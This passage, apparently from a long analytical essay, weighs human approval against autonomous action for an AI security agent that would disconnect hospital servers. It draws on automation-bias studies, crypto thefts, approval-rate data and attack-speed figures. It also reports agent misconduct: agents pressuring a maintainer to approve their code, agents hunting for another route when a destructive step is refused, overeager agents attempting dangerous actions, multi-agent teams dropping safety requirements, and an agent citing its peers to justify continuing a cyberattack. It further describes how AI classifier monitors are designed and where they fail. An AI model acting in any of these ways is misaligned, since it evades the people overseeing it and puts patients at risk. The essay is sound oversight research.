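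In another remark that Martin quotes, Chismon says that to some board members, a defensive mistake that brings the IT systems down would look much like a successful attack, "except that the board can’t shout at an attacker over the phone". This explains well why the first premise matters to the people in charge. But if disconnecting the servers were literally as bad as the attack, the hospital would gain nothing by doing it, even when the attack was certain. Containment makes sense because a few hours of working on paper are usually much better than losing the records.

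Chismon's argument supports the first two premises well, although it rests on reasoning and experience rather than measurements. It is weaker on the third, because human approvers also lack a clear signal of success. An analyst who approves a disconnection may never learn whether it was necessary. People can, however, add knowledge of the organisation, such as which wards are in the middle of operations. Chismon also wants a human to answer for each action. That is a reason to involve a person even if their judgment is no better than the agent's, so it belongs to a separate argument about responsibility.

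The argument is also explicitly about the present. Chismon calls the safety of autonomous defensive actions an unsolved problem, and the NCSC planned a research agenda on it. Heaton reports that the NCSC recommends starting with low-risk uses, where the tool advises a person, works on a limited set of systems, and any mistake is easy to undo.

### People make these mistakes too

The strongest objection to the argument is that it holds AI systems to a standard that people don't meet. People and ordinary software caused the CrowdStrike and Cloudflare outages. Engadget also mentions a 15-hour AWS outage in October 2025 that disrupted Snapchat and Venmo. Amazon blamed that outage on a bug in its automation software, and it was far more serious than anything Kiro is alleged to have done. The hospital therefore has to compare the agent acting alone with the agent acting under approval, because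 evidence that the agent makes mistakes isn't enough to show that a person should approve its actions.

This comparison is in some ways more favourable to sign-off than the objection implies. An approver can block the agent's proposals but can't start new ones, so adding one can reduce the number of mistaken disconnections but not increase it, provided the agent's proposals stay the same. However, the agent's designers might let it propose disconnections more freely if they expect a person to filter them. Even an approver who is worse than the agent at recognising attacks can help if the two make different mistakes. For example, the clinical manager may know nothing about ransomware but remember that the IT department announced a backup for that night.

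Even an excellent analyst may approve almost everything the agent proposes if they see only the agent's summary, and then sign-off adds little besides delay. How accurate people are when they work alone is therefore poor evidence for or against the third premise. The relevant figures are how many of this agent's mistakes an approver would stop and how many of its good steps they would refuse.

The objection has more force against rules that single out AI. If "an AI system" in the second premise becomes "an analyst", the argument works just as well, and its conclusion is that analysts need someone else's approval before they disconnect the servers. If the hospital let its on-call analyst disconnect them without approval, and the agent made fewer mistakes than the analyst, the hospital would need another reason to restrict only the agent. Otherwise it should base the rule on the action, whoever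 proposes it, as Amazon's peer review of production access appears to do.

One such reason is common-cause failure across hospitals. A few analysts at two hundred hospitals might misjudge a new version of some backup software, but if the hospitals all used the same agent, every copy might misjudge it on the same night, and all the hospitals would lose their records at once. They could then no longer send patients to one another. An agent could make fewer mistakes than the average analyst and still be more dangerous in this respect, so a hospital that uses the same agent as its neighbours has more reason to keep a person involved than error rates alone suggest.

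## Whether human approvers catch mistakes

Human sign-off helps only if approvers stop a good share of the agent's mistakes. The calculations so far use an illustrative share of 90%. To stop a mistaken disconnection of the patient-record servers, an approver has to see the action the software will actually carry out, pay attention to it, and judge it without relying on the agent or another approver. The approver's signature is valid even if one of these conditions isn't met.

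### When the screen shows a different action

The cryptocurrency exchange Bybit kept funds in a cold wallet, an account whose signing keys stay off the internet. At least three people had to sign each withdrawal, using Safe{Wallet}, a popular multi-signature product. On 21 February 2025, thieves took more than $1.4 billion from the wallet. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) calls this the largest cryptocurrency theft ever recorded.

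The thieves used a Safe developer's computer to insert malicious code into the web page where signers reviewed transactions, according to forensic reports summarised in CryptoSlate's *Bybit exploit tied to Safe developer machine vulnerability*. They didn't have to break into Bybit's own systems.

The signers saw a transfer from the cold wallet to a hot wallet, which stays online for everyday use. The page showed the correct destination and a web address belonging to Safe, according to Schneier on Security's *North Korean Hackers Steal $1.5B in Cryptocurrency* (2025). But their signing devices received a different transaction, which replaced the program controlling the wallet with the thieves' own. The thieves obtained three valid signatures this way, according to CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis*. They then controlled the wallet and could empty it without further approval.

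The threshold didn't help because the same false page fooled every signer. Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, said that "all the signers saw" it, according to Blockworks' *$1.4B Bybit hack raises questions over Safe’s transaction security*. Ten signers using that page would probably have signed too. Action binding worked, in that each signature covered the exact transaction that ran, but it didn't help because nobody had read that transaction.

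A second theft, in 2026, exploited approvals that never expired. Drift Protocol, a trading platform on the Solana blockchain, let any two members of its five-member Security Council approve administrative changes. According to BlockSec (2026), an attacker used phishing or misleading requests to get two members to sign malicious changes in advance. A signed Solana transaction normally expires quickly if nobody submits it, but the attacker used a feature called a durable nonce, which keeps a signed transaction valid indefinitely.

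Four Pillars, a research firm, traces the attacker's preparations to 23 March. Drift moved to a new multi-signature arrangement on 27 March, but the attacker obtained approvals from the new signers as well. On 1 April, the attacker used the stored approvals to take administrative control of the platform, listed a worthless token as collateral, switched off the withdrawal safeguards and withdrew assets worth about $285 million. The Market Periodical's *Solana-based Drift Protocol Blames $270 Million Hack on ‘Durable Nonce’* quotes a Drift statement blaming "targeted social engineering or transaction misrepresentation".

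Many users criticised Drift for requiring only two approvals out of five. The criticism is fair, because the attacker would have had to deceive each extra signer. A 15-minute approval window would also have helped by forcing the attacker to deceive both signers within that time. Neither change would have helped Bybit much, because a single false page reached every signer at once.

The thefts prove that this kind of deception can work, but not how often it does, because requests that signers examined and refused rarely make the news. Deception also doesn't require a false screen. *Incident Report*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes how test agents pressed a software maintainer to approve their code and the maintainer refused.

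### Automation bias

An approver who sees the right action may still approve it without enough checking. The tendency to accept a machine's recommendation in this way is called *automation bias*. Skitka's NASA report *Automation* describes an experiment in which 80 students each flew eight simulated flights. They steered with a joystick while watching a map and some gauges, and had to press the right button whenever the aircraft passed a marker or a gauge entered its red zone. Half of the students had a computer aid that announced these events and recommended a response. They knew that the aid sometimes made mistakes and that the gauges never did.

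The aid failed to announce 6 of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of these six on average, while students who monitored without it missed 0.18. On another six events, the aid gave a wrong recommendation that the gauges or map contradicted. Students followed 3.92 of these on average. Nearly a quarter of the students followed all six, and only one followed none.

The students underestimated the aid, judging its recommendations to be right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%, so thinking too highly of it doesn't explain why they did this. The aid also improved their overall results, from about 84 correct responses out of 100 to 89. A machine can therefore make people more accurate overall while leaving them poor at catching its mistakes, and the hospital approver's whole job is to catch them.

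The students were busy, and a gauge went back to normal after ten seconds if they did nothing. An analyst with one request and fifteen minutes should do better. But a student could check a recommendation by glancing at another part of the screen, whereas the analyst has to find out whether anyone scheduled a backup. That takes much more effort, at an hour when the analyst is likely to be tired.

### What an approval rate can show

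Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was designed to ask its user before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these requests. By August 2026, the figure was 97%, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

A careful reviewer would approve nearly everything if nearly everything were safe, so a high approval rate isn't enough to tell careful reviewers from careless ones. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 requests are dangerous. A perfect reviewer refuses those 20 and approves the other 98%. Someone who refuses 20 requests at random has the same approval rate but will usually catch none of the dangerous ones.

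If the hospital's agent raises ten false alarms for every real attack, the same 97% approval rate would almost certainly mean that the analyst was not checking its requests. A perfect approver would approve one request in eleven, or 9%. The illustrative approver from the earlier calculations, who accepts 10% of bad requests and 95% of good ones, would approve 18%.

Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they evidently read some of what they are shown. They reject only 3% of commands, which suggests but does not prove that they ignore them. Users may reject a plan as a matter of taste, and commands that follow from an accepted plan are likely to be acceptable too.

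Anthropic measured attention directly in a study of 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in an environment set up for the study. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced one ordinary request on screen. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. An automated classifier, an AI model that reviews each command in the user's place, blocked 89% of the same commands.

The hospital's staff might do better than 13.6%, because the testers weren't working on their own code, so they had little to lose, and they knew they were in a study. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to make the classifier the default. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

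Testers refused the dangerous command about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% of the time after 50 or more requests. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, though testers who click quickly may also be the ones who reach their fiftieth request. But five in six testers missed the command before they had much chance to get tired, so fatigue can't be the main problem.

If hospital approvers were this inattentive, sign-off would be hard to justify. With the earlier figures, sign-off was worthwhile as long as waiting let the attack do less than about 40% of its damage. If the approver stops only 13.6% of needless disconnections, that limit falls to about 2%. If the same leniency means the approver never refuses a justified disconnection, the limit is about 7%.

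Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, with an AI model grading the harm. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. Users weren't randomly assigned, so people doing riskier work may have preferred manual approval.

Many users avoid approval requests. Anthropic found that 62% had at some point bypassed permissions or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks off. A hospital that wakes its analyst too often can expect similar workarounds, such as a standing exception that staff create one night and never remove.

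### Brandwine's objection

Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, argued in a June 2026 interview with The Register that human approval isn't necessarily the gold standard. People who repeatedly approve an agent's actions start well, he said, but "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing* reports that he blames the normalisation of deviance, in which people take a shortcut, nothing terrible happens, and the shortcut becomes normal practice. For example, a nurse new to an emergency room responds to every alarm, but after weeks of false ones responds to fewer and eventually misses a real emergency.

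Brandwine would rather limit what each agent can do and trace everything it does to the person who deployed it. He argued from experience and gave no measurements, though Anthropic's figures are consistent with his argument. Because his argument is about repetition, it applies well to an agent that asks for approval forty times a day but less well to one that asks to disconnect the record servers twice a year. The problem for someone who gets two requests a year is lack of practice.

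Amazon still uses human approval, and it adopted a peer-review rule after the Kiro outage. That rule is compatible with Brandwine's view if reviewers see only a few important changes, but it suggests that he objects to routine approval rather than to all approval.

Brandwine also says that an agent can become fixated on a destructive step, such as deleting a database to upgrade it, and that if it lacks permission it looks for another way to do the same thing. He says that explaining the reason for the restriction works much better than just denying permission. If the hospital's analyst refuses a disconnection because of a backup job, the agent should therefore receive the reason along with the refusal. Otherwise it may try to isolate the same servers by changing the firewall.

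### Adding a second person

Adding a second approver may not make up for an inattentive first one. In *Automation bias and errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared two-person crews with people working alone. The crews were just as likely to miss events that the automation failed to announce, and just as likely to follow its instructions when other information contradicted them.

The experiment's failure to find a difference doesn't prove there is none, and a simulated cockpit differs from a security desk. Still, the crews resemble two approvers who read the same agent's summary. Crew members could also talk to each other, an advantage over the hospital's approvers, who may be in separate homes. We can't infer much from the experiment about two people who gather different evidence.

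A closer parallel is the medicine check on hospital wards, where two nurses often have to check a medicine before giving it to a patient. Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to children. The nurses nearly always did the mandatory double-checks, but rarely independently. Most checks were "primed", meaning that the second nurse already knew what the first had concluded. Primed double-checks did not reduce the number or severity of errors compared with a check by one nurse. Double-checks took an average of 6.4 minutes each.

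Medication errors were less common and less serious when nurses did a double-check that the rules didn't require, according to Patient Safety Learning's summary, *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020). Perhaps people check better when they choose to. It may also be that more careful nurses asked for a second check, or that nurses asked when they had more time. The study only observed what nurses did, so it can't separate these explanations.

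Other research on double-checking is thin. Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2020), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, reviewed earlier studies and found insufficient evidence that two checkers do better than one. Most of the studies that compared them didn't specify or examine whether the checks were independent, so they may have been testing primed checks. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices disagreed with the review's conclusion in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them*, which argues that hospitals should keep using independent checks where they are most useful.

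The second nurse can compare the drug, dose and patient with a prescription, but someone approving a server disconnection has no record that shows whether the attack is real. If nurses who have the right answer on paper gain nothing from a primed check, approvers who have only the agent's summary are probably even less likely to benefit. The medicine studies are weaker evidence about an approver who phones radiology, because most of the observed nurses didn't do anything similar.

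Extra approvers can make matters worse if they are inattentive enough. Suppose each of three people independently stops only 13.6% of bad requests, as Anthropic's testers did. A single approver lets 86% through. A 2-of-3 rule lets 95% through, because any two careless approvals out of three are enough. Requiring all three to approve lowers the figure to 64%, but unanimity always brings delays and problems with missing approvers. A hospital with poor approvers should try to improve them before it adds more.

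### AI systems as extra approvers

An AI approver answers within seconds at any hour, and Anthropic's classifier blocked dangerous commands at the same rate however long the session had lasted. In the company's study, the classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The human testers blocked only 6 of the 116 it missed, so requiring both to approve would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

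Those 6 are fewer than chance would predict. The testers caught about 15% of the commands that the classifier caught, but only 5% of those it missed. The commands the classifier missed were evidently harder for people to spot too, so treating the two checks as independent would overstate the value of combining them.

To keep the classifier independent of the agent it reviews, Anthropic gives it the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the files and web pages the agent has read. The agent's arguments therefore can't sway the classifier, and an attacker can't easily influence it with planted text. In an earlier test, it still let through 17% of 52 dangerous actions that overeager agents had attempted in real sessions. Usually it identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented.

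That design suits coding better than containment. Whether to delete a branch of a program depends largely on what the user asked for, which the classifier can read. But an AI approver can't judge whether to disconnect the record servers without reading the logs to see if an attack is under way. The attacker may have written some of those logs, so the text that fooled the agent may fool the approver too.

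An AI approver is more likely to share the agent's errors if both use the same model, and Li and Hai's results suggest that even different models share many errors. The agent and its AI approver should therefore at least come from different developers, and preferably look at different evidence.

AI reviewers can also fail because each leaves the problem to someone else, which has little to do with shared errors. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. The data made it impossible to do both, so the models had to choose between safety and cost.

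A single agent usually favoured safety, but a team of nine agents (one manager and eight coders, all running the same model) often didn't. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases that the team's programs caught was 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models, but 1 and 5 points for the remaining two. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, had already found gaps of this kind across twelve tasks.

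Srinivasan and colleagues then required a reviewer to approve each piece of work before the coder could finish it. They tried separate reviewer agents, coders reviewing each other, and the manager reviewing everything, then repeated all three with instructions to look for safety problems in the system as a whole. None of these arrangements reliably closed the gap.

Transcripts of the sessions suggest why. Agents in a team were less likely to test the finished program on real data, to notice that it would harm patients, and to fix the problem when they did notice. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. In a statistical analysis of the sepsis task, these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap. They explained much less of the gap in a second task, building a news recommender, where the link was consistent for only one model.

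The most reliable fix was to name one agent as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, and have the manager write down the safety requirements at the start. The hospital could copy this by making one AI reviewer responsible for a single question, such as whether the order would cut off a ward that cannot manage with paper records. But these agents were choosing between two goals, not judging whether an alarm was real, and every team used copies of one company's model, so reviewers built on different models might behave differently.

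Agents already show signs of taking cues from each other outside such experiments. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes an agent that justified continuing a real cyberattack by citing what its peers were doing. AI approvers should therefore vote without seeing one another's votes.

For now, an AI reviewer seems most useful for raising objections. It could compare the signed order with the description on the approver's screen, or point out that the list of servers includes one nobody mentioned. The human approvers would then see its objection and its reasons. Counting its "yes" as one of the two required approvals is harder to defend, because then one careless person and one deceived model could take the records offline.

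### Ways to make approval more reliable

The obvious protection against a false screen is a second display that an intruder can't alter from the first. Bybit's signers had hardware wallets that could show transaction details separately from the web page. Cyfrin's *Case Study Bybit Hack*, a lesson from a security training course, attributes the loss partly to signers not checking those details meticulously. This explanation is plausible, but it is a reconstruction of one theft, not a test of whether second displays work. It suggests that a second display isn't enough if people don't read it or can't understand what it shows.

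The hospital's action is easier to show to an approver than Bybit's because it fits in a sentence. The approver's phone could generate the description "disconnect record servers 1 to 4" from the signed order itself and display it. The web page would still provide useful background, but an intruder who altered it could not change what the phone displayed.

Sending approvers fewer requests should reduce their fatigue. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) proposes that software first block actions that are never acceptable and allow those that carry little risk, so that people see only what remains. The paper doesn't test this design. In Anthropic's figures, testers caught 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and 5% late in one, so a hospital that cut its requests drastically might triple the share of mistakes its approvers catch and still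 have them miss most.

Changing what approvers see first may therefore matter more. If primed checks are worthless, as Westbrook and colleagues' results suggest, the request shouldn't open with the agent's conclusion. The clinical manager could first answer a question that needs fresh thought, such as "Is radiology doing anything unusual tonight?", and then see the agent's recommendation. The second approver shouldn't see the first one's vote either, unless it is a refusal that comes with new information. None of these studies tested this arrangement on security staff, and it would delay the response by a few minutes, which a real attacker might use.

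Training has better support, though only for some mistakes. In the crew experiment, Skitka and colleagues found that teaching people about automation bias made them less likely to follow wrong instructions, but no better at noticing events that the automation had missed. This training is therefore more relevant to approvers, who mostly judge the agent's proposals, than to staff who look for attacks the agent has overlooked.

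Telling approvers that they will have to answer for their decisions may do little to help them catch mistakes. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested professional pilots in simulated flights and found that holding them accountable made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but they may already have been more conscientious.

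A hospital can measure how good its own approvers are by planting requests like the one in Anthropic's study. The test requests that AWS recommends show whether people answer, but not whether they answer correctly. If the hospital plants one unjustified request a month and an analyst refuses 9 of the 12 in a year, the analyst's true success rate could easily be anywhere from about 47% to 91%. That range is too wide for comparing two analysts, but it would rule out a rate as low as 13.6%.

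If every planted request in such a test is a false alarm, an approver can score perfectly by refusing everything, so the hospital also needs drills in which the evidence points to a real attack. Announced drills will overstate how well staff normally perform. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a hospital simulation with planted medication errors, participants caught or avoided a median of six out of eight problems, presumably helped by knowing that there were errors to find. Even then, they carried out a median of only one of the seven steps in a proper double-check.

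The test must also be safe to run. Anthropic changed only the text on the tester's screen, so approving the dangerous command did nothing. A hospital that copied this would be building a tool for showing approvers a false action, which is what Bybit's thieves needed. It would do better to set up a real but unimportant server and ask for approval to disconnect it, so that the screen always shows the real action.

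Review times are easy to record, since the software already has the times when it sent each request and received the answer. An approval two seconds after a request opens is good evidence that nobody read the request, but a slow approval is little evidence of a careful review. The nurses' double-checks took more than six minutes each, and the primed ones still had no benefit.

It would be more informative to record what the approver looked at, such as whether they opened the file server's logs or called the ward before answering. The software should record this at the time instead of relying on the approver's account the next morning, because pilots describing their decisions in Mosier and colleagues' study were prone to "remember" seeing confirming signals that had never appeared.

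## What it costs to wait for approval

Careful approval takes minutes, which an attacker can use to do more damage. Dropping human sign-off would save that time, but it is a small part of the total if the rest of the response takes hours.

### Approval's share of the response

The hospital's response has four stages. The agent notices the rewritten files in radiology (detection). The agent or an analyst works out what is happening and how to respond (investigation). The approvers decide whether to allow that response (approval), and the network equipment disconnects the servers (execution). Dropping sign-off removes only the approval stage.

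Organisations seldom publish approval times separately, but the response to an attack on the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure (DIVD), a nonprofit run by volunteers, gives a sense of scale. On 21 September 2026, attackers broke into its ticketing system through two previously unknown flaws, and AI agents ran the rest of the attack. *AI Agent Chains Zammad Zero-Days To Take Over DIVD Systems in Seconds* (Paganini, 2026) reports that an agent had full control of the system within seconds. *AI agents are making security's breakout-time metric obsolete* (Columbus, 2026) gives DIVD's own timings: 19 minutes to detect the attack, 19 hours to mount a first response, and another nine hours to contain it. A five-minute approval would have been about 0.3% of the total. DIVD's volunteers had to gather in person, so a hospital with staff on call should be faster. Even if the hospital took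 a tenth of the time, a five-minute approval would be only about 3% of its total.

Waiting for approval matters much more once software handles the other stages. ReliaQuest (2026), which sells automated response, says that organisations can contain a threat in 4 minutes with AI and automation but need 16 hours without them. The 16-hour figure is doubtful because the company's announcement gives it as a maximum in one place and an average in another, and ReliaQuest put the manual time for 2024 at 6.3 hours. The gap also includes time spent investigating by hand, so it doesn't measure the delay from approval alone. But if a hospital could contain an attack in 4 minutes without asking anyone, a 5-minute wait for approval would more than double its response time.

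### How fast attackers move

In 2026, several security companies published figures on how fast attackers move, mostly covering attacks in 2025. The table draws on CrowdStrike (2026), ReliaQuest, Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026), Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026), and Kutscher (2026), writing for Google's security business Mandiant in *M-Trends 2026*. All five companies sell detection or response, so they gain when customers worry about fast attacks.

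| What the company timed | Typical case | Fastest cases | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| First compromised machine to a second | 29 minutes (average) | 27 seconds | CrowdStrike |
| First compromised machine to a second | 34 minutes (average) | 4 minutes | ReliaQuest |
| Break-in to an attempt on the main login server | 3.4 hours (median) | | Sophos |
| Break-in to data theft | | 72 minutes | Palo Alto Networks |
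| Start of attack to data theft | About 79 hours | | Sophos |
| Break-in to handing access to another group | 22 seconds (median) | | Kutscher |
| Break-in to detection | 14 days (median) | | Kutscher |

The most alarming numbers are easy to misread. CrowdStrike's 27 seconds comes from a single intrusion. Palo Alto Networks' 72 minutes is for "the fastest cases", which were the fastest quarter of intrusions according to KBI.Media's *Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 Releases Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026), so at least three-quarters took that long or longer. The 22 seconds measures the time before one criminal group passes its access to another, not damage. It is now so short because the first group often installs the second group's software during the break-in. Such hand-offs occurred in only 9% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing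 off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

Even when an attack takes days, approvers can start deciding only after someone has detected it. In Sophos's cases, attackers stole data about 79 hours after the attack began, nearly two hours before the victim detected them, so even instant approval would not have saved that data. Sophos's figures come mainly from organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees, so large hospitals may detect attacks sooner.

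Attacks run by AI have become more common since the companies collected most of these figures. Columbus reports that by October 2026, CrowdStrike had already counted three times as many intrusions by AI agents in the second half of the year as in the first. One campaign hit at least 15 healthcare organisations in Argentina. After the defences at one of them blocked an agent's first attempt, the agent changed tactics within 29 seconds, and 17 minutes later it had copied five scrambled passwords from the server that manages logins. In July, an agent completed an attack on one of Amazon's decoy systems in under 13 minutes, although nobody was trying to stop it. Coker (2026) reports in *Microsoft* that the company has seen AI cut the time needed for data theft, password searches and movement between machines from days to minutes.

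An AI-run attack can take hours. Cornelißen (2026), in *Zehn Stunden, fünf Agenten, kein Zero-Day*, examines an intrusion in which AI agents carried out every step. It took just under ten hours, and Palo Alto Networks' investigators thought people would have needed about two weeks. A five-minute approval would have taken less than 1% of the attack's duration. Rapid7, another security company, reports that people still drive most of the attacks it tracks.

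The earlier model of reply times gives a rough idea of who would win a race between attacker and approvers. If each of three approvers takes six minutes on average to reply, the chance that fewer than two have replied after T minutes is:

3u² − 2u³, where u = e^(−T/6)

If the hospital needs approval from two of three people, an attacker who needs another 29 minutes when it asks would have a less than 0.1% chance of finishing before the approval arrives. An attacker who needs 4 minutes would have a 52% chance, and one who needs 27 seconds would almost always finish first.

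Detection and investigation also take time while the attacker is working. CrowdStrike used to tell defenders to detect an intrusion in one minute and investigate it in ten. Adam Meyers, who runs its threat intelligence, told Columbus that those targets are "kind of dead". Meeting them would leave 18 of the 29 minutes, and the attacker would still win only 0.7% of the time. But an attacker who needs four minutes would finish before anyone asked for approval, so dropping approval would not help unless the hospital also automated the investigation.

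Real approvers will probably respond more slowly than those in the model, because attackers prefer to strike when staff are asleep. Sophos found that attackers launched 88% of ransomware outside business hours, and that 37% of the attacks with a known start time began between 11 pm and 3 am.

### The case for removing approval

The journalist David Geer argues in *The Intent Architect*, an essay for the military communications association AFCEA, that approval has become the weak point in defence. An AI attacker can cross a network while a request to isolate one server waits for an analyst, and Geer calls the "20-minute approval window" an eternity. An attacker can also generate thousands of different attacks for pennies, but each one takes up a salaried analyst's time, and tired analysts miss the attacks that matter. Geer would have a commander decide in advance what the system may do, such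 as isolating any machine used to move through the network without permission, and review the system's actions afterwards.

Geer gives no source for the 20 minutes. In the essay's example of an attack, the analyst spends them on triage, working out whether the alert is serious, which is mostly investigation rather than approval. If the AI system did the triage and gave the analyst a clear question, the hospital could save much of that time and still require approval. The argument about cost is harder to answer, since a hospital that needs two people to approve every small step will run out of staff long before the attacker has to stop.

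Others who want more automation would limit it to familiar threats. In CRN's *Automating More Security Decisions Key To Keeping Up With AI Attacks* (2026), Gonen Fink of Palo Alto Networks suggests responding to known threats fully automatically and having people look at the completely new ones. Most of the people CRN interviewed sell security products. One of them, Paul Nguyen of the start-up Permiso, says that someone who takes down the chief executive's email worries about getting fired. This weakens the case for sign-off, because approvers who expect more blame for a needless shutdown than for a successful attack will refuse too many good requests.

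Early containment can also be much less disruptive than the shutdown that makes people want approval. The security company Darktrace describes a customer who had set its product to ask a person before acting. A device downloaded a malicious file, nobody confirmed the response in time, and the attack continued. Darktrace says that in autonomous mode the product would have blocked that one device's outgoing connections for an hour. This is a vendor's account of its own product, so it is weak evidence that the block would have worked, but the proposed step is modest. The hospital's agent could similarly isolate the radiology workstation for an hour, interrupting one room's work, while it asked people about the patient-record servers.

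Even the intrusion that took ten hours has prompted calls for this kind of automation. Abdullahi, in *AI Agents Helped Breach an Enterprise Network in Under 10 Hours*, recommends playbooks that cancel stolen credentials, end logged-in sessions and isolate cloud systems. Aubley (2026), in *Autonomous AI Defense*, goes further, urging defenders to "take AI off the leash". Aubley runs a company that sells autonomous defence, but the system the article describes still needs human approval to isolate high-value systems, which would surely include the patient-record servers.

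### When waiting pays

The earlier test for sign-off treated the harm from waiting as a single number. A fuller version takes account of how long the wait is and how fast the damage grows. It uses these quantities:

- p is the chance that the threat is real.
- C is the cost of a mistaken action.
- r is the share of mistaken actions that the approvers stop (s in the earlier test).
- w is the share of right actions that they wrongly refuse.
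- L is the loss if they refuse a right action.
- d is the damage that a real attack does per minute.
- t is the wait in minutes.

If the hospital acts at once, it pays C whenever the alarm is false, so the expected cost is (1 − p)C. If it waits, it pays C only for the false alarms that the approvers let through, but a real attack now costs it something too. Either the approvers refuse and it loses L, or they approve after t minutes and it loses dt. The expected cost of waiting is therefore:

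(1 − p)(1 − r)C + p[wL + (1 − w)dt]

Waiting is cheaper than acting at once when:

(1 − p)rC > p[wL + (1 − w)dt]

The left side is the expected saving from mistakes the approvers stop, and the right side is the expected cost of their refusals and delays. Suppose, for illustration, that the agent is right 90% of the time, a needless shutdown costs $200,000, refusing a shutdown during a real attack costs $500,000, and the attack does $1,000 of damage a minute. The values of r, w and t come from the earlier calculation of how many approvers to require.

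| Rule | r | w | t (minutes) | Saving | Cost of waiting | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One approver | 0.9 | 0.05 | 6 | $18,000 | $27,630 | Act at once |
| 2-of-3 | 0.972 | 0.00725 | 5 | $19,440 | about $7,730 | Wait |
| 3-of-3 | 0.999 | 0.143 | 11 | $19,980 | about $73,000 | Act at once |
| 2-of-5 | 0.919 | 0.00003 | 2.7 | about $18,370 | about $2,440 | Wait |

A single approver would be a bad choice even if that person answered instantly, because wrong refusals would still cost 0.9 × 0.05 × $500,000 = $22,500, more than the $18,000 saved. A 3-of-3 rule would also be a bad choice with instant answers. Under a 2-of-3 rule, the second and third approvers help mainly because they can outvote someone who wrongly refuses.

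Under a 2-of-3 rule, acting at once is cheaper than waiting for approval if an attack does more than about $3,600 of damage a minute. An attack that does $500,000 of damage at a steady rate exceeds that if it finishes in less than about 2 hours 20 minutes. On these figures, the hospital should wait if an attack takes the 79 hours that Sophos found typical, and act at once if it takes 72 minutes, like the fastest quarter of Palo Alto Networks' cases. Under a 2-of-5 rule, waiting remains cheaper up to about $7,550 a minute, and the 72-minute attack falls just below that limit. Adding approvers can therefore be an alternative to dropping approval, provided the extra people can be reached quickly.

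The small step that Darktrace describes can also change whether it makes sense to wait. When damage is running at $5,000 a minute, the hospital shouldn't wait for 2-of-3 approval. If isolating the radiology workstation immediately cut the damage to $1,000 a minute, the hospital could wait for approval on the servers.

The agent's accuracy matters even more. With one real attack for every ten false alarms, as in earlier examples, p is about 0.09. The hospital should then wait for 2-of-3 approval even if a real attack would do all $500,000 of damage before anyone replied, because the approvers would save it about $177,000 per request and the lost time would cost about $45,000. But if the agent is right more than about 96% of the time, acting at once is cheaper than waiting for 2-of-3 approval, even at $1,000 a minute.

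These results depend on the approvers being as good as the table assumes. If each one stops only 13.6% of bad requests, as Anthropic's testers did, a 2-of-3 rule stops about 5%. The saving then falls to about $1,000, while the delay alone costs $4,500. The results also assume that refusing a needed shutdown does two and a half times as much harm as a needless shutdown. If it did twenty times as much, as in the earlier examples, waiting for 2-of-3 approval wouldn't be worthwhile with this accurate agent, even if everyone answered instantly.

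Another weakness is that the formula assumes damage accumulates at a steady rate. Ransomware may do almost nothing for an hour while it spreads and then encrypt everything in minutes. The average wait is then of little use, and the hospital needs to know how often approval would arrive after encryption starts. A hospital may also be unable to put a dollar value on the harm to a patient who receives the wrong drug. The formula is most useful for finding which number would change the decision, so the hospital knows what to measure.

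### Machines that don't wait

Electrical engineers automated the disconnection of short-circuited power lines long ago. When lightning or a fallen tree causes a short circuit on a high-voltage line, a device called a protection relay detects the abnormal current and signals a circuit breaker to disconnect the line, usually within about a tenth of a second. Nobody could approve that in time, and waiting could destroy equipment or destabilise the grid.

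The relay acts only within settings that engineers choose in advance, and it disconnects as small a section of the network as possible. Most faults on overhead lines are brief, so many breakers automatically reconnect the line a moment later and disconnect it for good only if the fault is still there. A hospital could copy the practice of disconnecting small sections more easily than the automatic reconnection, because an intruder, unlike a lightning strike, may still be there when the machine is reconnected.

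Relays can also turn a local failure into a widespread blackout. On the afternoon of 14 August 2003, several power lines in Ohio had failed, some after sagging into trees, and their load had moved to the Sammis–Star line. A relay on that line measured high current and low voltage, which resemble a distant short circuit, and disconnected the line, although there was no short circuit. The load moved again, relays disconnected more lines, and about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power.

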